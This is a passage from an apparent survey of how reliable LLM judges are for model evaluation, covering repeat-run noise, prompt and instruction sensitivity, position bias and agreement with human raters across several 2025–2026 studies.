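Haiku had the most stable verdicts and the most stable overall ranking, yet its top five changed at least as often as might be expected with a noisier judge. This was because two models competing for fifth place had nearly equal scores and tied in three runs, so one changed verdict out of 500 was enough to swap them. The stability of the top five therefore depends at least as much on how close the fifth and sixth models are as on the judge.

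A tau of 0.90 means that two runs put about 2 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. For the noisiest judge, the two runs that agreed least had a tau of 0.69, or about 7 pairs. Yagubyan warned that leaderboards based on one run can be unstable even when the answers stay fixed. In Ayyagari's data, models with similar scores changed places between runs, but the top place and the broad division between strong and weak models were stable.

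### Judge noise and prompt noise

Re-running the judge on the same 500 prompts can't show whether the ranking would hold on another 500. Ayyagari estimated both kinds of uncertainty with a bootstrap, applied to each of the nine pairs of neighbors in a ranking of ten:

1. Draw 500 prompts with replacement from the original 500, and use the same draw for both models.
2. For each drawn prompt, pick one of the judge's ten runs at random and take its verdicts.
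3. Recalculate both models' scores and note which is higher.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times. If the higher-ranked model is ahead in fewer than 95% of the repeats, count the pair as unresolved.

Comparing two models on the same prompts, as in Miller's question-by-question comparison, removes the variation in prompt difficulty that affects both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

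Ayyagari then removed one source of noise at a time. To leave only prompt noise, the bootstrap used each prompt's average over the ten runs, as if the judge were perfectly repeatable. To leave only judge noise, it kept the original prompts and drew a random run for each.

| Benchmark and judge | Unresolved with prompt noise alone | With judge noise alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
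| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

With the Gemini judge, six of the nine pairs of neighboring models on Arena-Hard are unresolved, and six would still be unresolved if the judge never changed a verdict. A perfectly repeatable judge would resolve one more pair in one row and none in the other six rows. The prompt list causes most of the uncertainty about which of two neighbors is better.

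The two counts can't simply be added, because most of the pairs that judge noise makes hard to tell apart are already hard to tell apart because of prompt noise. Also, when sources of noise are independent, their variances add, not their standard deviations. If prompts alone gave the difference between two models a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge alone gave it 1 point, the combined standard deviation would be √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points. Removing the judge's noise would reduce that by only about a tenth.

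These counts are a coarse measure because a pair can become less certain without crossing the 95% threshold. They also depend on the models in the ranking, since models closer in quality would leave more pairs unresolved.

Prompt noise also matters only to someone who wants to know about prompts beyond the list. That is usually the case, but a company might have collected the 500 questions its customers ask most and want to know which of two models answers them better. The list is then the whole population, and once the answers are fixed, the judge's inconsistency is the main remaining source of chance error. The middle column is the relevant one for this company, and three or four unresolved pairs out of nine on Arena-Hard is a lot.

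### When one pinned run is enough

Someone who needs only an average over several hundred prompts has a good case for pinning one judge, setting its temperature to 0 and running it once. If a model wins half of its 500 Arena-Hard comparisons, the standard error of its win rate after one run is 2.24 points, including the judge's noise. Having the Gemini judge assess every answer five times would reduce that to about 2.15 points, but it would take 2,000 more verdicts, and adding 43 prompts would achieve the same. Re-judging helps somewhat more when comparing two models, because their shared prompt noise cancels and the judge's noise doesn't, but Ayyagari's bootstrap accounts for this and still shows little gain.

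Pinning the judge's version matters more than repeating the run. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 5 of the 45 pairs of models, more than twice as many as two runs of either judge typically did. A leaderboard could therefore change because its judge was updated without notice, even if the models on it stayed the same.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark, supports the case with a different judge and different tasks. It compared 39 models on work for public administration, such as summarizing official documents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge assessed 200 items for each metric ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 95% interval for the average score was only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores on each task spanned at least 0.21, so the noise in the judge's scores is too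 small to make a weak model look strong.

It could still swap neighbors, since 39 models in such a range are less than 0.01 apart on average. But, as in Ayyagari's study, neighbors were hard to tell apart even without counting the variation from repeated judging. When Dalerci and colleagues resampled the items, the intervals of neighboring models were clearly separate for 7 of 38 pairs in summarization, 2 in question answering and 1 in topic extraction. (Ayyagari's paired test would probably separate more, because checking whether intervals overlap ignores the item difficulty that the models share.) Dalerci and colleagues normally give every dataset equal weight, including one with just 40 items. When they weighted the same verdicts by dataset size instead, the number of models that could not be distinguished from the best at question answering fell from 16 to 4.

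*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support. It studied judges that grade plans for using software tools, such as which functions to call and in what order, and compared their grades with those from a program that has the correct plan. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed average agreement with the program by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 points for another. Rewriting the judging instructions changed the average by up to 6.5 points.

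Verma and colleagues treat the 0.6 points as an upper limit on the variation between runs, but they never had a judge grade the same plan twice under the same settings. Many grades could rise and fall and cancel out in an average over some 3,800 plans. They also told the judge to give full marks unless it saw a clear violation, which probably left few close calls. The result is good evidence that temperature barely affects this average, but it doesn't show that the individual grades are stable.

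### Where one run falls short

The argument for running each prompt once applies only to the average score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) lists several uses in which each verdict counts, including labels for training a model on preferences and flags that send an answer to safety review. If a judge like Gemini flags answers for review, an average disagreement rate of 5% means about 1 answer in 20 would get a different decision on a second pass. Decisions on borderline answers would change most often, and changes that offset each other in the average would still affect individual answers.

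An evaluator also can't tell from one run whether the judge is as steady as Haiku or as unsteady as Sonnet 4.5. Judging 500 comparisons a second time would measure a disagreement rate of 5% to within about 2 percentage points, and cost about 5 dollars at Ayyagari's prices.

A bigger problem is that a run with one judge doesn't show how another judge would score the same answers. Ayyagari's judges gave the same MT-Bench answers average scores ranging from 7.6 to 9.6. On Arena-Hard, the rankings from Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 had a tau of 0.64, which means they ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently, while two runs of Gemini differed on about 1. The judges agreed more closely on AlpacaEval, with taus between 0.87 and 0.96.

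Dalerci and colleagues found something similar for individual answers. Three judges' scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much as one judge's repeated scores. The researchers still publish results from a single judge, partly because using several would cost more. They name the judge on their website so that readers can take it into account. They also note that GPT-4o mini is strict about whether the source text supports a claim, which suits public administration.

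Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results, such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Flash". Twelve held in all ten runs of the Gemini judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The second count makes the results look more fragile than they are, because a single contrary run out of as many as 40 counts as a failure. Four results held in every Gemini run but not in every run of the other judges, and one of these failed in only one run. Another was that Claude Opus 4.5 beats its predecessor, Opus 4.1. That result held in all ten Gemini runs, but in only five of ten Haiku runs and four of ten for each of the two Sonnets, so those three judges mostly didn't separate the two models.

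When Ayyagari used the majority verdict from each judge's runs instead, ten of the 15 results held. In two of the five failures, every judge preferred the other model in every run, which suggests that the expectation was wrong or that the judges share a bias. In one of these two cases, the preferred model wrote much longer answers, and the result became unclear after Ayyagari corrected for length.

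### What could change these numbers

All the judges ran on one company's cloud platform, and none came from OpenAI. Differences between them may partly reflect how the platform runs each model. Ayyagari also didn't prevent the platform from reusing a stored verdict when a request was repeated. The platform can't have done this every time, because then no verdict would have changed, but occasional reuse would make a judge look steadier than it is. If the platform reused Haiku's verdicts more often than Sonnet's, part of the gap between them comes from that reuse.

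The Gemini judge's minimal reasoning budget may also affect its stability. More reasoning might make its verdicts more stable by letting it finish its analysis, or less stable by giving small differences more steps in which to grow, so its 5% figure applies only to this configuration.

Ayyagari capped the tested models' answers at 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, about 13% by a conservative count. Judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers, which could explain some of their disagreement on Arena-Hard. The cutoffs can't explain why a judge changed its verdict between runs, since the judge saw the same text each time.

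The models also wrote each answer only once, so none of these figures include variation in the answers. The bootstrap omits it too, because it assumes a model would always give the same answer to a prompt. A model's score could therefore vary more between complete runs than the 0.7 points attributed to the Gemini judge's noise.

### Rules for reporting

Ayyagari proposes that anyone who publishes a leaderboard or a comparison based on an LLM judge should:

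- judge every answer at least five times, and state the judge's version, temperature and reasoning budget
- report both the share of items whose verdict ever changed and the disagreement rate on those items, along with the number of runs
- publish the verdicts from every run, so that others can calculate their own intervals
- call two neighboring models tied unless a paired bootstrap separates them
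- when presenting a new method, give the probability that it beats its actual competitor, not just the baseline
- make sure that the provider isn't returning stored verdicts
- use at least two judges from different model families, or limit the claim to the judge used.

The paired test addresses the largest source of uncertainty in Ayyagari's results, and it needs no new verdicts. The demand for five runs has less support. Five runs barely improve the average and are too few to settle the verdict on an individual item. If a model loses a comparison five times out of five, its true chance of winning could still be as high as 45%. An evaluator with the budget for five runs would probably learn more by running several judges once each and repeating one of them to measure its noise.

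## One judge under eight sets of instructions

Ayyagari did not change the judges' instructions between runs. Another evaluator could reasonably have told them to put accuracy first, or to skip the explanation, and would have got some different verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke measured how many verdicts depend on choices like these, and repeated every set-up unchanged for comparison.

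The experiment uses the 500 prompts in the hard part of Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. About half are coding problems and the rest are mathematics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, had answered each prompt once, and those answers never changed. GPT-4.1 judged them at temperature 0 under every combination of three choices:

- Criteria: Arena-Hard's own instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first, correct mistakes in the two answers, and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. The accuracy-first version ranks a correct answer above a more helpful one that contains errors, and drops the step in which the judge writes its own answer.
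- Output: the judge either reasons before its verdict or gives only a label.
- Task description: the judge gets either no description or a sentence saying that the prompt comes from a coding-assistance task, which is false for the mathematics prompts.

The default set-up has Arena-Hard's criteria, reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and each of the other seven set-ups twice, for a total of 17 runs, all on one day.

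In each run, GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders on a five-step scale, from −2 (o3-mini is much better) to +2 (GPT-4.1 mini is much better). Yorke averaged the two verdicts. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are even.

### What changes when nothing changes

GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in the three default runs. These scores are about a point apart, but the outcome differed between two runs on 21.2% of prompts on average. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favor and 49 in o3-mini's, so the changes mostly canceled out. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the other changes were into or out of a tie.

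The 21.2% is far above the 0.13% to 9.7% that Ayyagari measured in pairwise comparisons. Yorke deliberately picked two models with a published score close to 50, which made many prompts close calls. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, either of which can change. The scoring rule counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win, but counting those cases as ties lowers the figure only to 19.3%.

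Yorke suspects that the output format matters most, because the label-only set-ups fall within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so the format can't explain the whole gap. A good part of it is probably due to how close the two models are, and a pair further apart would presumably show fewer changes.

The changes are also more common on the benchmark's close calls. Yorke used the third default run to measure how clearly the judge preferred one answer, then compared the first two. Those two runs disagreed 43% of the time when the third had a tie, and about 5% of the time when it had one of the two largest margins.

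### Subtracting the noise

If a researcher switches from the default to the accuracy-first criteria and compares one run of each, 26.9% of outcomes will differ on average. Most of those would have changed even under the same criteria, so it would be wrong to attribute the full 26.9% to the switch.

Yorke therefore subtracts the disagreement that each set-up has with itself:

$$\text{excess} = D_{\text{between}} - \frac{D_{\text{default}} + D_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

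Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the share of prompts whose outcomes differ between one run of each set-up, and the other two terms are the shares that differ between two runs of the same set-up. Two default runs disagree on 21.2% of prompts and two accuracy-first runs on 19.3%, which averages to about 20.2%. Subtracting this average from the 26.9% that differ between set-ups leaves 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 9.1. The new criteria therefore account for about a quarter of the changes, or about 33 prompts.

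The subtraction works because if the instructions made no difference, a run of one set-up would disagree with a run of the other exactly as often as two runs of the same set-up disagree. For a single prompt, let $p_k$ be the chance that the default gives outcome $k$ (win, loss or tie) and $q_k$ the chance that the new set-up does. Two default runs then disagree with probability $1 - \sum p_k^2$, and one run of each set-up disagrees with probability $1 - \sum p_k q_k$. Putting these into the formula gives

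$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This difference is zero when the two set-ups behave identically and positive otherwise. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of subtraction and points out that, as a result, almost any change of wording will have some effect, so a test that finds one proves little, and what matters is the size of the effect.

The excess can also be positive when the judge's usual verdict stays the same. Suppose the judge picks answer A on 60% of runs and B on 40% under the default set-up, but always picks A under the new one. The excess is then 16 points, although the judge usually picks A under both. Yorke counts this as part of the effect, which is reasonable, but it means the excess combines changes in the judge's usual verdict with changes in its consistency.

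Each set-up needs its own repeat because their disagreement rates differ so much. If Yorke had measured only the default's noise and subtracted it from everything, the excess would have been 5.7 points for the accuracy-first criteria, and 20.5 points instead of 28.2 for the label-only version of the default.

### Results for the eight set-ups

| Set-up | Average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Disagreement between its own runs | Excess (points) | Ties |
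|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | | 21.2% | | 18.5% |
| Default + description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy-first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy-first + description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
| Label only + description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy-first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
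| Accuracy-first, label only + description | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

The accuracy-first criteria changed the score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. A researcher who looked only at scores would have concluded that the criteria made no difference.

The task description had the smallest effect, and most of that effect came from prompts for which the description was false. The excess was 5.5 points on mathematics prompts, where the judge was wrongly told to expect coding assistance, and 2.2 points on coding prompts, which could be due to chance.

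Asking the judge for only a label, with no reasoning, lowered the score by 4.1 points and changed 41.6% of outcomes. 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and 4.0% switched winner. A tie counts as 50, so extra ties pull a score of 53.5 towards 50, which could account for most of the drop. GPT-4.1 mini came out ahead in all four set-ups with reasoning and very slightly behind in all four without it.

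We can't attribute this to the missing explanation alone, because under Arena-Hard's criteria the label-only version also drops the instructions to write an answer first and to correct mistakes. Yorke compared whole sets of instructions, so any of the differences between them could be responsible.

Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. With one run per set-up, 162 prompts had the same outcome under all eight set-ups, and 30 had a different outcome from the default under all seven alternatives.

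Even when the judge has a clear preference in the default set-up, its verdict is more likely to change under new instructions than on a simple repeat. On the prompts with the two largest margins, unchanged default runs rarely disagreed, but switching to another set-up still raised disagreement by an average of 8 to 10 points.

### Why bare labels repeat so well

Two runs of a label-only set-up disagreed on just 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts. The likely reason is that a judge that gives only a label writes just a few tokens, while one that reasons first may write hundreds of words, and rounding could change any of them. (Yorke measured the difference in repeatability but didn't test its cause.)

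A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. GPT-4 caught more errors in Zheng and colleagues' math test when it solved the problems first, and a judge that skips this step may consistently overlook the same error.

The most repeatable set-up in the table also has the most ties, which is another reason for suspicion. Yorke counts a prompt as tied whenever the two verdicts cancel out. That happens when the judge calls a tie both times, but also when it rates whichever answer comes first slightly higher. Some of the set-up's consistency could therefore be position bias. Yorke has published the raw verdicts, so someone could check this.

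*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after lowering a judge's temperature to make it more repeatable. Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 comparisons under 48 different prompts, in both orders. Two calls with the same prompt and order disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. But the part of total disagreement due to the choice of prompt rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. Combining verdicts from both orders also produced more ties at temperature 0.

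The formula for the excess shows how this can happen. If a judge picks answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, the excess is 4 points. If lowering the temperature turns these slight preferences into fixed verdicts, always A under the first wording and always B under the second, the excess is 100 points. Random variation at the higher temperature had hidden how much the wording mattered. An evaluator who runs a single prompt at temperature 0 will see nearly perfect consistency and no sign that another wording would give a different answer.

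*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that asking judges for a verdict without an explanation generally made them less consistent on easy comparisons, by the paper's own measures. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

### A failing program that won

Yorke can measure how often verdicts change but usually can't tell which ones are right, because few of the prompts have an answer that a program can check. One that does is a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all, yet in a round of runs in May the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win under the default set-up. The judge chose o3-mini under the accuracy-first criteria, and also under the default set-up when Yorke repeated it in August.

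This single case can't show that accuracy-first instructions are generally better. On three other prompts, both answers passed every check that Yorke applied. The judge still named winners, and each model won on each prompt under at least one set-up. Differences in presentation presumably decided these verdicts.

### 11th, 7th and 11th

Yorke also ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models in each of the three default runs, using Arena-Hard's own scoring method and its published verdicts for the other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th of 28 in the first run, 7th in the second and 11th in the third. Several neighboring models were within about two points of each other, so a change of one point was enough to move it four places. The ranks could have moved more if Yorke had also re-run the verdicts for the other 27 models.

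A comparison of two averages can still be reliable despite this noise if the gap is more than a few points. Repeating the evaluation unchanged can produce a gap of one point, and changing the output format can eliminate a gap of three or four.

Uses that depend on individual verdicts are in more trouble. Yorke lists several such uses as hypotheses, without having tested them:

- Regression tests compare a new version of a model with the old one to find prompts on which it got worse. In Yorke's data, 49 outcomes moved against GPT-4.1 mini between the first two default runs, although its answers were identical. A developer would have 49 apparent regressions to investigate, and none would be real.
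- Preference labels tell a model in training which of two answers is better. Developers who discard ties would rarely get a reversed label from a simple repeat (2.0% of prompts), but which pairs they keep would depend partly on luck. If both answers are correct, a label may also teach the model to prefer a style of presentation.
- Safety flags are probably least dependable on the disputed answers that need them most. Yorke's judge compared pairs of answers, so the rate for a judge that flags single answers would need its own measurement.

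Large regressions and clear preferences should mostly remain when the set-up changes. For results that rely on individual verdicts, Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative set-ups in advance, repeating each one unchanged, and reporting both the change in the score and the share of outcomes that differ.

### Judge instructions in other settings

Yorke's packages differ in substance as well as wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested wording more directly, with pairs such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave 880 items to 25 judges and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself.

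| Task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The large loss for coherence comes mostly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge's ratings more ways to differ from one another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, they could not establish that the loss for the last two tasks exceeds 2 points, their threshold for a practically meaningful effect.

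The effect on an average can be much larger when the judge rates single answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide which answers to 400 HarmBench requests were harmful, using 12 versions of the instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Two versions with the same structure gave 13.3% and 33.3%. The first called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment and the second called it a seasoned content safety specialist, with some other changes of phrasing.

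Zhang never ran the same version twice, but noise can't explain a range this wide. Even if a second run changed a fifth of the verdicts, the rate over 400 requests would vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. A better explanation is that some wordings make the judge stricter. In a harmfulness test, this moves every borderline verdict in the same direction, whereas in a pairwise comparison it partly cancels because it affects both answers. A change in strictness would also explain why Zhang's rankings of the six tested models stayed fairly stable (an average Kendall's tau of 0.89) while their scores moved.

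The effect also varied widely between models and between categories. GPT-4.1's harmful rate moved by only 2.1 points. Across all the models, the rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright was also the least stable category in Larsen's data, so people who write safety tests would do well to report it separately.

Two studies found much smaller effects. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer provided. Making the instructions more or less detailed changed 2.5% of verdicts on average and shifted accuracy by 0.4 points. Some of that 2.5% is probably noise, since changing how much the judge reasoned changed 2.0% of verdicts without significantly affecting accuracy.

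Detailed instructions made the judges stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with minimal instructions and 52% with the most detailed ones. Because the judges made only about 21 errors per 600 answers, this shift amounts to roughly six verdicts. The task was easy to judge, but on the 47 answers that the judges found ambiguous, the level of detail changed 17.5% of verdicts.

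Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the safety policy that judges apply to records of what AI agents did. Three people checked that each rewrite meant the same as the original. Rewriting the policy changed the verdicts of four small models more often than rerunning the original did, by up to 9.1% of verdicts. For three of the four, the most disruptive rewrite moved the policy's exceptions to a different place. For the larger GPT-5.6 sol, rewriting changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the small models' rates would probably be lower on a typical sample.

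Stronger judges may generally be less sensitive to instructions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found that the average accuracy of the two strongest varied by less than one point across three prompts. But for a single judge in a single language, the best and worst prompts were typically 5.5 to 9.6 points apart.

The same instructions may also affect different judges differently. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected about a million ratings from four open models in 27 languages. For the same texts, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Yorke's eight set-ups all used GPT-4.1, so the size of each effect, and perhaps its direction, could differ with another judge.

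## Repeatable judges checked against people

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still pick the worse answer, so an evaluator must compare its verdicts with human ones. Norman and colleagues did this for 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts at temperature 0. They used 2,391 answer pairs from MT-Bench that experts had compared, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, where each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer.

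### Steady judges with a favorite position

Seventeen of the judges assessed the MT-Bench and JudgeBench answer pairs several times in each order. Norman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each judge's repeated verdicts were, and counted the pairs on which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Five of the judges show the range of results.

| Judge | Alpha between repeats, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
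|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most consistent judges across repeated runs, yet swapping the answers changed many of their verdicts. Qwen's verdicts almost never change when the order stays the same, so the swap must account for nearly all of the 18.9% that changed. MiniMax M2.7's alpha implies that two runs in the same order would disagree on 6% or 7% of pairs, so perhaps a third of its changes after a swap are ordinary noise.

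The paper mainly measures position bias by how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, and reports 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and chooses the same answer twice, each position gets one win, so only pairs whose verdict changes can move the share away from 50%. If 18.9% of pairs change, the share can move by at most 9.5 points, not the 19 reported for Qwen. Ties may explain the difference, because an unbiased judge that calls a fifth of all pairs ties would favor the first answer in only 40% of verdicts, which might be counted as a bias of 0.10. The share of changed verdicts is a safer measure, and it still shows a strong position bias in both judges.

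Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap with scores for single answers. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers and Qwen to 92.3%, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34). Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97, which is surprisingly high for nine people working independently, so the study is worth repeating with other raters.

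In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test a judge in two steps. They first check that its scores stay consistent when the instructions contain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They compare its scores with people's only if it passes. This order is sensible because the first step needs no human labels.

### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.51

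Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges, a gap the paper attributes to agreement by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can't explain the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.849 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.70. The paper assumes three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), but that lowers chance agreement to a third and raises kappa to about 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to produce a kappa of 0.51.

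For Gemini 3.1 Pro, correcting for chance accounts for about 15 of the 34 points, and ties probably account for the other 19. The 84.9% leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Suppose people call 20 out of 100 comparisons ties and split the other 80 evenly between the two answers. A judge that never declares a tie but matches people on 85% of those 80 then matches them on 68 of the 100. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.47, which is in the range that Norman and colleagues report.

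The RewardBench results fit this explanation. That benchmark has only two labels and no human ties, so kappa should be close to twice the agreement minus one, and it is within about 0.04 of that for every judge. The 85% on MT-Bench is therefore a fair figure for comparisons in which people had a preference, but it can't be compared with a kappa that also covers cases where they had none.

The benchmark also matters a lot when choosing a judge. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench are between 0.38 and 0.51, but on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, so a judge can do well there without being able to tell whether a proof or a program is right.

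### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

An evaluator who only wants a ranking may not care about errors in individual verdicts, as long as they cancel out. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether they do. Five judges from three providers re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine models (each battle compares two responses and has a user's vote). Every judge saw each battle twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If a judge's two verdicts didn't name the same winner, the battle counted as a tie.

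Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that the median Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the voters' ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Battles with three identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 94% |
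| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 81% |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | |

The kappas are low partly because judges could declare ties, while Han and Kim had removed all battles in which the voter didn't choose a winner. When the judges' ties are excluded too, the kappas correspond to Luna matching the vote in roughly 54% of battles and Flash-Lite in roughly 70%. A judge that matches only 70% of individual votes can still put 34 of 36 model pairs in the right order.

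Luna's ranking was close to useless as a substitute for the voters'. Its reasoning was turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or that setting caused the poor result. Opus and Sonnet, the two larger judges, agreed less with the voters than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. The larger judges may weigh correctness more and presentation less than a casual user does. If so, their disagreement with the voters isn't necessarily a fault.

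For 23 pairs of models, the human win rate was at least 10 points from 50%. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of these pairs, while 25 human votes were enough on only 15. A judge applies much the same standard every time, so its verdicts are less noisy than votes from many different users. But collecting more verdicts doesn't help with a judge like Luna, which failed on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

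### What a second provider's judge adds

Evaluators without human labels often repeat a comparison with another provider's judge and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs of models where the votes showed a statistically clear winner. Precision is the share of a judge's clear conclusions that match the voters', and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs on which the judge reaches a clear conclusion. With two judges, a conclusion counts only if both reach it.

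| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for two judges from different providers. The whole gain came from correcting Luna, since checking it against either of the other judges removed six of its seven wrong conclusions. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so combining them was no better than using either alone.

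Using Luna to check Haiku would have eliminated 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one. The evaluator couldn't have known this without human votes, because agreement looks the same whether the second judge is good or bad.

A third judge would have helped a little by showing that Luna kept disagreeing with the other two. That would have been a reason to examine Luna more closely, though an outlier can be the only judge that is right. Comparing the judges with human votes on a few hundred battles would be a more direct test, and that many battles is enough to tell a judge that matches 54% of votes from one that matches 70%.

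The study is small, and its main result depends on one badly aligned judge. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing part of the results. They disclose the change and give a logistical reason, but with so few judges, a sixth could have noticeably changed the averages.

### One vote per battle

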